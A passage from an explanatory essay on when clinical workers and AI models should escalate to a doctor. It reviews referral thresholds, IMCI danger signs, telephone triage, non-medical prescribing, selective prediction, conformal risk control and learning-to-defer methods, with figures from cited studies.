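On a list, all of these would lead to the same referral. With a 3% threshold, being 51 is no longer enough. (The likelihood ratios may not hold in an ordinary GP clinic, where patients are less likely to have cancer and have not already been through another doctor's hands.)

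A threshold makes the trade-off visible, so people can argue about whether 3% is right. It doesn't entirely solve the problem with lists, because NICE still has to turn the threshold into a set of symptoms that a busy GP can use. Suppose 100 patients have one symptom, 100 have another, and three in each group have cancer, so each symptom carries a 3% risk. If the same three patients have cancer in both groups, and nobody else has both symptoms, then referring for either symptom sends 197 people to find three cancers. The risk in the combined group is 1.5%, half the threshold. Anyone adding a flag therefore needs to know how many sick patients it finds that the existing flags miss.

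That requires data, which many flags lack. The right threshold also depends on the disease. Three per cent may be sensible for a cancer that a hospital can investigate over a couple of weeks, but it would be too high a risk to accept before calling an ambulance for possible sepsis.

### Danger signs in sick children

Mandatory referral has been tested on the largest scale in child health. Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI) is a World Health Organization (WHO) protocol for nurses and other staff at small clinics. A simpler version, integrated community case management, lets community health workers treat pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria in villages. Under both, the worker must refer a child who has any one danger sign, such as convulsions, unusual sleepiness or being unable to drink.

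Children assessed under IMCI need referral much more often than patients with back pain. Among 7,195 children in Uganda, Tanzania and Niger, 9.6% had an IMCI classification that required urgent hospital referral, according to *Management of severely ill children at first-level health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa*.

The accuracy of the signs varies a good deal between places. *Managing the Sick Child in the Era of Declining Malaria Transmission* cites two studies that compared them with the need for hospital referral. Sensitivity was 46% and specificity 79% in Kenya, against 86% and 64% in Bangladesh. If 100 of 1,000 sick children need a hospital, 46 of them would be referred at the Kenyan rates, along with 189 children who don't need one. At the Bangladeshi rates, 86 would be referred, along with 324 who don't need one.

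The measured accuracy also depends on the definition of a correct referral. In the Kenyan study, the signs had a sensitivity of 89% for death among admitted children, about twice their sensitivity for the need for referral. *Performance of prediction rules and guidelines in detecting serious bacterial infections* (Keitel, Kilowoko and colleagues, 2019) applied IMCI to the records of 1,005 Tanzanian children with fever and found much worse performance. Sensitivity for serious bacterial infection was 36.7% and specificity was 70.3%, so a positive result barely changed the odds. But the study counted any bacterial infection that required antibiotics, including urinary infections, and its data excluded children who needed immediate life-saving treatment, the group in which danger signs should work best. The Tanzanian result is therefore stronger evidence that IMCI misses treatable infections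 than that it misses dying children.

These figures apply when trained researchers or clinicians look for the signs, but health workers often don't look for all of them. In *An Evaluation of the Quality of IMCI Assessments*, Horwood, Vermaak and colleagues (2009) observed 77 nurses in South Africa during 1,357 consultations, and an IMCI expert then re-examined each child. All the nurses had at least three years of nursing training and had taken an 11-day IMCI course. Only nine of them asked about the three general danger signs in every child they saw. As a group, the nurses recognised just under half of the severely ill children.

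The nurses had the IMCI booklet, and all but one consulted it at least once while the observers were there. They failed to ask about a symptom or stopped before reaching a conclusion more often than they reached the wrong one. They were most thorough about whatever the mother had come in for and skipped questions that seemed unrelated to it. This is natural in a busy clinic, but asking about danger signs helps most when nobody has thought to mention them.

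Asking did not always produce the right answer, either. For 125 of the 789 children with a fever, the carer told the expert about it but had not told the nurse when she asked. So a worker or program that asks every question can still miss about one in six fevers.

Ethiopia's programme gave health workers better support for following referral rules. Miller, Amouzou and colleagues (2014), in *Integrated Community Case Management of Childhood Illness in Ethiopia*, observed 137 salaried health workers who had a year's basic training. Nearly all had taken a further six-day course, and 87% of their health posts had received a recent supervision visit. The workers treated 79% of children with diarrhoea correctly and gave unnecessary antibiotics to 6% of children. Yet they checked all four danger signs in 62% of children, referred 54% of those who needed it, and managed 34% of the severely ill children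 correctly.

The same gap between treating and referring appears in western Uganda. *Quality of care in integrated community case management services in Bugoye, Uganda* reports that village health workers gave the right treatment to 94% or more of children with malaria, pneumonia or diarrhoea. When a malaria test was negative and the protocol called for a referral, they made an appropriate one only 44% of the time. These workers could clearly follow a protocol, but referring may be harder than handing over medicine because it sends a worried parent on a journey that costs money and may not help. Miller and colleagues suggest that some of the Ethiopian workers treated severely ill children themselves because they doubted that the parents would go. A "must refer" rule leaves the worker no discretion on paper, but she may still use some if she thinks that following it will leave the child without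 care.

A few studies suggest that simpler tools and practice help:

| Place | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of Congo | A simplified tool with training | Workers checked all relevant danger signs in 63% of children, against 26% in the comparison group; they correctly referred 20 of 23 children with danger signs, against 7 of 14 |
| Bondo, Kenya | Six months of coaching | Assessors agreed with 67% of decisions about children with danger signs, up from 13% |
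| Burkina Faso | An electronic version of IMCI | Workers identified 12 of 16 children with danger signs, against 14 of 25 in the comparison districts |

The Congolese result, from *Testing a simplified tool and training package*, is the most encouraging, although the researchers did not assign the workers at random. The Kenyan result, from *Coaching Community Health Volunteers in Integrated Community Case Management*, rests on only nine referred children at the six-month check. The Burkina Faso study, *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI*, was a randomised trial and is the most relevant to software, because a program can require an answer to every question. But it included too few children with danger signs to show whether the difference was real.

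Judgement may also explain some of these rules' success. *How well do clinical prediction rules perform in identifying serious infections* tested several rules on the records of 11,023 children in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands. Where serious infection was rare, one short decision tree detected more than 90% of cases. Its first question is whether the clinician feels that something is wrong, so the rule in effect starts with a judgement clause.

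### Nurses on the telephone

Telephone triage nurses decide how soon a caller needs care and from whom. They can't see or examine the patient, so their work is the closest human equivalent of a chatbot's.

Red flags and mandatory referral work quite well on ordinary calls. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, 24 physicians assessed recordings of 1,294 real calls to two Danish out-of-hours services. They judged that nurses using decision-support software had under-triaged 3.7% of calls to a clinically relevant degree, compared with 7.3% for GPs. However, the nurses over-triaged more often, in 9.1% of calls. The result counts against the idea that wider authority always means safer decisions, although the study can't separate the nurses' skill from the effect of the software. The physicians judged the calls by listening to them, so they could have missed any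 danger that never came up in the conversation.

Triage looks much worse in studies that use simulated patients. Researchers write the patient's story in advance, so they know what the nurse should find out and how urgent the case is. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, people posing as patients telephoned 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres without being detected. On average, staff asked 21% of the questions required by the agreed standard. They underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls and overestimated it in 1%. These cases were of low or moderate urgency, and the researchers note that triage staff respond very accurately to high-urgency ones.

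Other evidence is less reassuring about high-risk callers. *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, a systematic review by Huibers and colleagues (2011), found that in studies of real calls, triage was safe for 97% of all patients and 89% of those with urgent problems. In studies with simulated high-risk patients, it was safe for only 46%.

These figures are compatible. Most people who ring an out-of-hours service have nothing seriously wrong, so a nurse could give many of them poor advice without harming them. If 5% of callers are in danger and she misses half of those, 97.5% of her calls still end safely. Simulated patients describe serious problems, so poor advice to them is much more likely to count as unsafe. They may also be harder than real patients, because researchers choose stories that are easy to get wrong and tell the caller to volunteer little. A real caller, such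 as a frightened parent, might also ring back or go to hospital despite poor advice. The true rate for dangerous calls is probably between 46% and 89%, but nobody can tell where from these studies.

The Dutch researchers also gave callers matched stories that differed in one decisive answer. A nurse who never asked that question could still send one of the two callers to the right place by luck, and a test based only on where patients went would count this as a success. But she would send a patient with the other answer to the wrong place, so a fair test also has to check which questions she asked.

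Another Danish study, *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, links missed urgency to callers who describe their symptoms in unexpected ways. A heart attack is harder to recognise over the telephone when the caller describes tiredness and a bad stomach instead of the textbook symptoms.

### When nurses and pharmacists prescribe

The results are best where non-physicians take on continuing care for patients who already have a diagnosis. *Non-medical prescribing versus medical prescribing for acute and chronic disease management* (Weeks and colleagues, 2016), a Cochrane review, covered 46 studies with more than 37,000 participants. Nurses prescribed in 26 and pharmacists in 20. Their patients did about as well as doctors' patients, or slightly better, on blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes control, and were about as satisfied.

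This strongly supports delegating such work, but the conditions were favourable. The prescribers were registered professionals, often with extra training in the disease they were managing. Many could adjust doses as well as repeat them, and many could consult a doctor. They also saw patients again, so a nurse who set a dose too low would see the effect in the next blood pressure reading and could correct it before it did much harm. The trials therefore tested trained people with some discretion and regular feedback, rather than a referral list by itself.

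They also provide less evidence about safety than their size suggests. Average blood pressure can improve across a clinic even if one patient has a stroke that a doctor would have foreseen. The review's evidence on adverse events was much weaker than its evidence on blood pressure.

Pharmacists treating infections have a harder task, because they have to decide what is wrong with someone they may never have met. In New Brunswick, Canada, Beahm and colleagues (2018) followed 750 patients whom community pharmacists managed for urinary tract infections, and about 89% were free of symptoms two weeks later. That is a good result for women like the fictional Amy, although many bladder infections clear up anyway and the study had no comparison group receiving ordinary care. The study is less informative about women like Ruth, who had signs of a kidney infection. If pharmacists overlooked a dangerous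 illness in one patient in 1,000, a study of 750 patients would have a nearly even chance of including no such case.

England's Pharmacy First could eventually provide much better evidence because of its scale, but counts of consultations or antibiotics supplied won't measure under-escalation. To measure it, researchers would need to link each pharmacy record to what happened to the patient next, such as a hospital admission for a kidney infection within a week or two. They would also need a comparison group of similar patients who went to a GP first, because GPs miss kidney infections too.

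## How does a model decide that it is too unsure to act?

A model can defer when it estimates that it is too likely to be wrong, as well as when a listed red flag appears. Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction. The idea dates back to 1957, when Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* treated the reading of worn or badly printed characters as a statistical decision, in which a machine could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow returned to the problem in 1970, and the resulting rule is now known as Chow's rule.

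### What a mistake costs

Suppose a wrong action costs *C*, an escalation costs *c*, and a correct action costs nothing. If the agent has a probability *p* of being wrong about a patient, acting costs *pC* on average, while escalating costs *c*. Acting is cheaper when

*pC* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c*/*C*.

With *C* = 100 and *c* = 2, the threshold is 2%. A renewal with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of 1, so the agent should act. At a 5% chance the expected cost is 5, and it should escalate. (Read the same way, NICE's 3% threshold treats a missed cancer as about 33 times as bad as a referral.)

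Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of the rule, which multiplies the probability of each possible mistake by a score for its harm and adds up the results. Say a patient has a 1% chance of being overdue for a blood test, with a harm score of 20, and a 0.5% chance of an undiagnosed ulcer, with a harm score of 1,000. The chance of any mistake is at most 1.5%, below the 2% threshold. But the expected harm is 5.2, nearly all of it from the ulcer, so the agent should escalate.

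The rule assumes the clinician gets every escalated case right. If she might also be wrong, the comparison should include her error rate. The rule also treats *c* as fixed. In the hypothetical clinic, where the doctor has time for 240 cases a week, the 241st escalation makes another patient wait, so *c* is higher for that escalation than for the first.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the agent only has to know which side of the threshold a case falls on, not the exact value of *p*. A 0.1% chance of error and a 1% chance, for example, lead to the same decision when the threshold is 2%. But a threshold that low still makes the decision hard, because the agent has to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, and checking whether it can takes hundreds of similar cases. A model's calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match how often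 it is right, and Chow's rule requires good calibration near the threshold.

The hardest part is often agreeing on how bad each outcome is, such as how many minutes of a doctor's time it is worth spending to prevent one bleeding ulcer. A clinic can avoid deciding this directly by choosing the highest error rate it will accept and letting the agent handle as many cases as possible within it. Or it can fix the share of cases the agent must handle and minimise the errors. Franc and colleagues proved that all these approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which is to act on the cases with the lowest expected loss, up to some cutoff. The hypothetical clinic could therefore start from its doctor's 240 appointments and require the agent to handle the other 76% of requests. That choice still implicitly weighs errors against escalations. If the last case the agent handles has a 4% chance of error,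 the clinic is behaving as if a wrong renewal were only 25 times as bad as an escalation.

### Coverage and the errors that remain

Coverage is the share of cases the model handles itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. In the first section's example, the agent renewed for 860 of 1,000 patients and was wrong about 5 of them, so its coverage was 86% and its selective risk 0.6%.

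A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk on the vertical axis against coverage on the horizontal axis. If the model's confidence is informative, the curve starts low on the left, where the model handles only the cases it is most confident about, and rises towards its ordinary error rate at full coverage. The curve is flat if the confidence is useless, and deferring cases then makes work for someone else without lowering the error rate on the cases the model keeps.

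Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this for a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Without deferral, the model was wrong about 6.5% of the time.

| Target error rate | Coverage on new pictures | Errors among pictures the model labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
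| No deferral | 100% | About 6.5% |

Deferring the least certain tenth of the pictures removed nearly two thirds of the errors, but the model would have labelled most of the deferred pictures correctly. Over-escalation is normal with this method, even when the confidence score is good.

An agent can have a low selective risk and still miss many of the patients who need a doctor. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients need a doctor, and the agent renews prescriptions for 950 patients, including 19 of those 50. Its selective risk is 2%, but it has missed 38% of the patients who needed a doctor.

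A 2% selective risk target limits the agent's average error rate across the cases it acts on, while Chow's 2% threshold applies to each case separately. Suppose the agent renews prescriptions for 900 patients with a 0.5% risk each and 50 patients with a 10% risk each. Its average error rate is 1%, well within the 2% target, but Chow's rule would escalate all 50 of the riskier patients.

### Setting the cutoff from past cases

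Nobody knows the true probability of error for a given patient, but developers can still set a cutoff by running the model on past cases that have known correct answers and were not in its training data.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method sorts these cases by confidence, picks a cutoff, and counts the errors above it. It then calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. If that rate is below the target, the method tries a looser cutoff; if not, it tries a stricter one. For *k* errors in *m* cases, the upper bound *b* is the error rate at which

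probability of *k* or fewer errors in *m* cases = *δ*,

where *δ* is the chance the clinic will accept that the true rate is higher than the bound. If there are no errors, the left side is just (1 − *b*)*ᵐ*. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%, a clinic needs 149 cases above the cutoff without one mistake. At the 99.9% confidence that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, it needs 342. Five errors in 500 cases is an observed rate of 1%, but the 95% bound is about 2.1%, so it would just fail. (These figures are for a single cutoff chosen in advance. Searching through several takes somewhat more data, and the method corrects for this.)

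The confidence score only has to rank cases, because the method counts the actual errors. A badly calibrated score would still work if it gave the risky patients the lowest confidence. If the score ranks poorly, the bound is still valid but may be far from the target.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different kind of guarantee, on the average loss for the next case. Their method chooses the least strict cutoff for which

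(total loss on *n* past cases + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *B* is the largest possible loss and *α* is the target. Adding *B* amounts to assuming that the next patient will go as badly as possible. If a wrong renewal counts as 1 and anything else as 0, a clinic with 999 past cases and a 1% target can allow nine wrong renewals.

Those nine mistakes are measured against all 999 patients, including the ones the agent escalated. An agent that renewed for only 90 of the 999 and got nine wrong would meet the target, even though a tenth of its renewals were mistakes. A more useful guarantee would limit under-escalation directly. To get one, a clinic can calibrate only on patients who needed a doctor and count each one the agent failed to escalate. With 99 such patients and a 5% target, it could allow four misses. Finding these patients is difficult, because if 5% of requests need a doctor, someone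 has to review about 2,000 requests to find 99.

The guarantee also holds only on average over repeated calibrations. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss no more than 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a single calibration could easily exceed 10%.

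The original method requires a loss that never rises as the cutoff gets stricter, and selective risk doesn't behave this way. If an agent handles 100 cases with two errors, and a stricter cutoff removes 20 cases that were all correct, its error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a guarantee for this case by adding a correction to the target:

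2 × max(*α*, 1 − *α*) × E[*K*] / (*n* + 1).

Here *K* is the largest number of places the cutoff moves in the ranked list of cases when the developer leaves out one past case. The developer has to estimate its average, E[*K*]. With a 2% target, 999 past cases and an average shift of five places, the guaranteed error rate is just under 3%.

| Method | What it limits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
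| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Error rate among cases the model handles, with a chosen probability such as 99.9% | Past and future cases are independent draws from one population |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss on the next case | Exchangeable cases; a bounded loss that never rises as the cutoff gets stricter; a strictest setting that always meets the target |
| Angelopoulos's extension | Average error rate among cases the model handles | Exchangeable cases; a cutoff that barely moves when one case is left out |

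Cases are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so the next patient could equally have been one of the past ones. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that the trained model must stay fixed. A company that upgrades its language model therefore loses the guarantee until it recalibrates, even if the new model is better and the patients are the same.

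All of these methods also take the "correct" answers on trust. For prescription renewals, those answers are usually a physician's opinion.

### Reading a language model's confidence

An image classifier scores every category on a fixed list, so Geifman and El-Yaniv could use the highest score as its confidence. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its probabilities are for the next token. Two words for the same decision, such as "renew" and "approve", can therefore split the probability between them. If the model has just written a paragraph in favour of renewal, "renew" is a very likely next word even if the paragraph contains a mistake.

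A developer can also prompt the model to rate its confidence, or train it to do so. Another method is to run the model several times, perhaps with different instructions, and use agreement between the answers as a measure of confidence. This avoids problems caused by differences in wording but takes more computing time.

*DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) compared several of these approaches on two test sets, one of 60 transcripts of simulated emergency calls and one of 69 doctor–patient interviews from history-taking exams. At regular points in each conversation, a model could name a diagnosis or defer. The study also made the model name one at every point, to check whether it had been right to defer. Deferring counted as correct if the forced diagnosis was wrong, and committing to a diagnosis counted as correct if the forced diagnosis was right. Choosing at random between the two would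 score 50% on average.

| How the model decides whether to defer | Emergency calls | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the diagnosis it wrote, combined with a trained estimate of correctness | 58% | 42% |
| Top score from a diagnosis classifier | 74% | 38% |
| Trained to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" | 77% | 58% |
| Instructions alone, Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 56% |
| Instructions alone, GPT-6 Sol | 76% | 57% |
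| DoC, trained on when to commit | 79% | 62% |

Token likelihood did badly on both sets, while a model trained to state its confidence did about as well as much larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI that were only told they could defer. But none of the approaches was reliable on the interviews, and two did worse than chance. The table compares whole methods, each with its own cutoff and diagnoses, so a better cutoff might change the ranking. The researchers also turned off the large models' extended reasoning, which may have hurt their results.

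### Epilepsy prescribing in Uganda

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, used agreement between versions of a prompt to judge how unsure a model was. They had clinic notes for 699 patients, most of them children, at two Ugandan referral centres. For each of a patient's first three visits, a language model read the notes and proposed three combinations of drugs from a list of ten. The researchers counted the model as right if its first choice matched the treating doctor's prescription, ignoring doses.

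The model learned local practice from 50 patients at the first centre. Over 15 rounds, it compared its proposals with the doctors' prescriptions and turned recurring mistakes into written instructions for itself. The researchers kept the five versions of these instructions that worked best on another 20 patients. Each version's first, second and third choices received weights of 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04. The confidence in a combination was its average weight across the versions, with better versions counting for more. If four of five equally good versions rank valproate first and the other ranks it second, the confidence in valproate is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 70%.

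| Cases the model handles | Agreement with the doctor, first centre | Agreement with the doctor, second centre |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 25% | 96% | 99% |
| Most confident 50% | 90% | 95% |
| All | 70% | 75% |

The confidence score is clearly informative, since disagreement with the doctor fell by two thirds or more when the model handled only the more confident half of cases. With a 2% error limit, however, the model could handle only the most confident quarter of cases at the second centre. At the first, its disagreement rate was 3%, above that limit, even when it handled only its most confident 14% of cases.

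A model's proposal can differ from the doctor's choice and still be acceptable. Two neurologists reviewed proposals from a simpler version of the system for 20 patients, including 13 the researchers had picked because the model got their cases wrong. The neurologists found the model's output acceptable in 104 of 120 judgements. Agreement with the doctor also doesn't prove that a treatment is good, since a doctor may prescribe a drug because it is the only one the family can afford.

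The model did worse on visits where the treatment changed. At the second and third visits, doctors kept the same drugs 85% of the time at the first centre and 77% at the second, so a program that copied the last prescription would usually match them. When the doctor did change the drugs, the new combination was among the model's three proposals only 39% of the time at the first centre and 56% at the second. This is worrying for renewals, where the agent's main job is to notice the patient who should not get the same prescription again. If a tenth of the cases it is confident about need a change, it could miss them all and still agree with doctors 90% of the time.

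Rajesh and colleagues chose their cutoffs after seeing the test results, to show the trade-off. They say a clinic would have to fix its cutoff in advance, and that clinicians should oversee every recommendation.

### When to commit during a consultation

The epilepsy model works from a finished note, but a chatbot receives information about a patient gradually and has to decide when it has enough. DoC ("defer or commit") trains a small language model to make this decision. The model processes a conversation led by a clinician and, after every two utterances, either gives a diagnosis or defers.

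The training conversations came with a final diagnosis but no record of when it became clear. To estimate when it did, Ge and colleagues had a model guess the diagnosis eight times at each point in the conversation, and looked for the earliest point after which at least six of the eight guesses stayed correct to the end. They excluded the opening of the conversation, where a correct guess would be mostly luck. Everything before the chosen point became an example of when to defer. They then retrained the model and repeated the process until the estimates stopped improving.

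The second stage of training used whole conversations and rewarded the model for committing to a diagnosis early, being right the first time and staying right. A correct first diagnosis earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4.5, and never committing lost 1.5. By Chow's reasoning, on these points alone, naming a diagnosis scores better on average than never committing whenever the chance of error is below about 45%. That threshold may be sensible for a suggestion to a paramedic, who can ignore it, but an agent that sends prescriptions would need a much heavier penalty for mistakes.

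DoC's first diagnosis was correct in 76.7% of the emergency calls and 51.2% of the interviews. Claude Opus 5 was somewhat more accurate, at 82.8% and 53.6%. DoC committed early, on average 22% of the way through the calls and 38.5% of the way through the interviews. After committing, it changed its diagnosis less than the other models did, and it failed to give the right diagnosis at 16.4% of later points in the emergency calls. Stability is useful in an assistant, but a renewal agent may send the order as soon as it commits, so a later correction could come too late.

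One clinician with emergency medical training rated DoC's behaviour as helpful in 35 of the 60 emergency calls, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. The clinician complained most often about wrong diagnoses, and also about timing and diagnoses that changed after the model had committed. These ratings are weak evidence about real use because they come from one person who reviewed simulations with the correct answers visible.

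In DoC, deferring means waiting for more of the conversation. For a renewal agent, that would be closer to asking another question than to escalating, so the agent would also have to learn when to stop asking and escalate.

### Where a cutoff fails

A cutoff can stop working when the patients change. Suppose the hypothetical agent keeps its 90% sensitivity and specificity but moves to a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients need a doctor, instead of 50. It now renews for 740 patients, including 20 who need a doctor, so its selective risk rises from 0.6% to 2.7%.

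The Ugandan centres show how much a change of clinic can matter. Rajesh and colleagues also trained two conventional statistical models at the first centre. For patients on a single drug at their first visit, these models included the right drug among their three suggestions about 70% of the time there, but only about 40% of the time at the second centre. The language model's rate barely changed, from 90% to 87%, but its confidence cutoff did not carry over exactly. At a confidence of 0.85 or more, it handled 56% of cases at both centres, and disagreed with the doctor in 14% of those cases at the first and 8% at the second. A clinic adopting an agent therefore needs to check the cutoff on its own patients, including a sample of the cases the agent was confident about, because reviewing only the escalated cases would not reveal such a difference.

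A model can make some errors with high confidence. The neurologists in the Ugandan study found that the simpler system repeatedly made the same kinds of mistake, such as treating an old medication as current or favouring drugs that were hard to get locally. Running a model five times won't expose a mistake it makes every time. A confidence score also can't reflect information the model wasn't given, such as an ulcer that the patient doesn't mention. Ge and colleagues note a similar limit in emergency care, where responders don't always say aloud what they notice about a patient's skin or what a monitor shows.

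Even a cutoff that works on average can leave some patients with much more risk than others. If an agent renews for 900 patients with a 1% error rate and 100 patients with an 11% error rate, its overall rate is 2%. Differences of this kind are plausible. At the first Ugandan centre, the doctor's choice was among the model's three proposals for 90% of first visits where the patient needed one drug, but for only 31% where the patient needed several. (These figures are for all cases, before any deferral, and a good confidence score would escalate more of the harder ones.)

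A clinic can set a separate cutoff for each group of patients. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) supports a similar approach, in which separate cutoffs for each category of answer can give a better trade-off than a single cutoff when a model's probabilities are wrong. Separate cutoffs for groups of patients would even out the errors, but the group with harder cases would wait for a doctor more often. The clinic would also need data from every group. If a group makes up 1% of requests, the clinic would have to collect at least 14,900 requests to find the 149 error-free cases that support a 2% limit. Until it has them, it can exclude the group, as the nitrofurantoin PGD does with pregnant women.

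## How does a model learn when a clinician would do better?

A case that is hard for a model may be just as hard for a clinician, and Chow's rule does not account for this. Learning to defer estimates how likely both the model and the clinician are to be wrong about a patient.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a melanoma-detection model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

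### The rule

As before, a wrong action costs *C* and an escalation costs *c*. Let *m* be the model's chance of being wrong about a patient and *h* the clinician's. Acting costs *mC* on average, while deferring costs *c* + *hC*, so the model should defer when

*C*(*m* − *h*) > *c*.

With *C* = 100 and *c* = 2, this rule and a fixed 2% threshold can disagree:

| Model's error | Clinician's error | Cost of acting | Cost of deferring | Learning to defer | Fixed 2% threshold |
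|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 4 | 5 | Act | Defer |
| 4% | 1% | 4 | 3 | Defer | Defer |
| 30% | 29% | 30 | 31 | Act | Defer |

A clinic can fix Chow's rule by adding the doctor's average error to the threshold if she is equally likely to be wrong about every patient. For example, if she is wrong about 3% of patients, the threshold rises from 2% to 5%. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer is equivalent to using a fixed cost when her error rate is the same for every patient. But if her accuracy varies, a 5% threshold would make the model keep the patient in the middle row, whom the doctor should see.

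In the bottom row, the model acts despite a 30% chance of being wrong, because the doctor would hardly do better. The rule only chooses between two decision-makers, and here neither should decide until someone has ordered a blood test. An agent that uses learning to defer therefore needs a separate limit on how much risk it may take.

### Training the model and the handover together

A developer could train a model as usual, estimate its errors and the clinician's separately, and compare them. Madras and colleagues instead trained the model and its deferral decisions together, to minimise the loss of the whole system:

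system loss = (1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × clinician's loss,

where *s* is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides. Training can't change the clinician, so the model has to adapt to her strengths and weaknesses.

The researchers tested this on health insurance and court records, using a second model to simulate the human decision-maker. The simulated human had extra information, but the researchers made it unreliable for one group (men, in the health data) by flipping 30% of its answers for that group. The deferring model learned to send it fewer of that group's cases. On the court records, the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone, even though the simulated human was less accurate overall than the model.

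Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method a firmer mathematical basis. The natural goal is to minimise the number of wrong decisions, whether the model or the clinician makes them. But training makes many small adjustments to a model by following the slope of the loss. Most of these adjustments change no decisions, so the number of mistakes stays flat until it suddenly jumps. Developers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

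Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give. The model assigns each possible answer a score, and the scores add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is

−log(score of the correct answer) − *k* × log(score of "defer"),

where *k* is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 if she was wrong. When she was wrong, the model can lower its loss only by raising the score of the correct answer. When she was right, it can also do so by raising the score of "defer".

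They proved that this loss is consistent, meaning the model that minimises it makes the same decisions as one that minimises the actual number of mistakes. Suppose renewing a patient's lisinopril is right with probability 96%, and the clinician would be right with probability 97%. The scores that minimise the loss are 0.96/1.97 = 0.487 for "renew", 0.04/1.97 = 0.020 for "don't renew" and 0.97/1.97 = 0.492 for "defer". The model defers, which is correct if deferring carries no penalty. If the penalty is 2, as in the table, the model should act, so the developer has to include that penalty in the loss. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) does this by adding a fixed penalty to the expert's weighted error.

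The consistency guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. Mozannar and Sontag argue that joint training is most useful when neither is available, because a limited model can concentrate on the cases the human gets wrong. In one test on small photographs, the simulated expert knew five of the ten categories. With only 2,000 training pictures, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for a method that estimated the model's and expert's confidence separately. With the full training set, its average advantage across several simulated experts was about one percentage point. A model trained this way may be especially bad at the cases it passes to the clinician, so a clinic shouldn't use it to cover for an absent doctor.

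*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learning to defer with real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate and the radiologists 91.9%. Standard learning to defer, in which either the AI or a radiologist decides each case alone, was no better than the AI, at 92.0%. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system could also pass the X-ray to a radiologist along with the AI's assessment. Simpler loss functions also worked better than one with formal guarantees.

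This was a hard test for the standard method. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their readings into one imaginary radiologist, which hid individual strengths that a model could have used. On two larger sets of X-rays, the standard method beat both the AI and the radiologists by one to four percentage points, but the researchers had simulated the AI's answers in those tests.

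A model's own uncertainty is still useful when the model also estimates the clinician's error. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added this uncertainty to learning-to-defer algorithms for several diagnoses. For fluid around the lungs, the deferral rate fell from 69% to 36% with no loss on a combined measure of sensitivity and predictive value.

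### Several clinicians with limited time

When several clinicians are available, the model can estimate each one's chance of error and choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose an error costs 100. A GP has a 3% chance of error and costs 2 to consult, while a pharmacist has a 3.5% chance and costs 1. The expected costs are 5 for the GP and 4.5 for the pharmacist, so the case should go to the pharmacist if she has the authority to decide it.

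Limited time changes which patients the model should pass on. Suppose the hypothetical clinic's doctor has 100 appointments left this week and must choose between two groups of 100 patients:

| | Model's error | Doctor's error | Mistakes prevented by seeing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 9% | 1 |
| Group B | 6% | 1% | 5 |

A model that ranked patients by its own uncertainty would send the clinician group A, while a model that learned to defer would send her group B, where she can do more good. Mozannar and Sontag used a similar ranking on chest X-rays, sorting them by how far the score for deferring exceeded the score for the model's best answer. But patients arrive one at a time, so an agent must decide what to do with Monday's requests before it sees Friday's.

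*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each person can receive in each batch, such as one working day's cases. A monthly limit would not be enough, because a doctor could stay within it and still be overloaded on a single day. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of these methods learn from past data, while its own method learns who is good at what as cases come in.

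Staff also change. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) trains a model on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small set of that expert's past decisions. The method worked on traffic signs and skin lesions, particularly when the experts differed a lot. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a way to choose between experts that requires no training.

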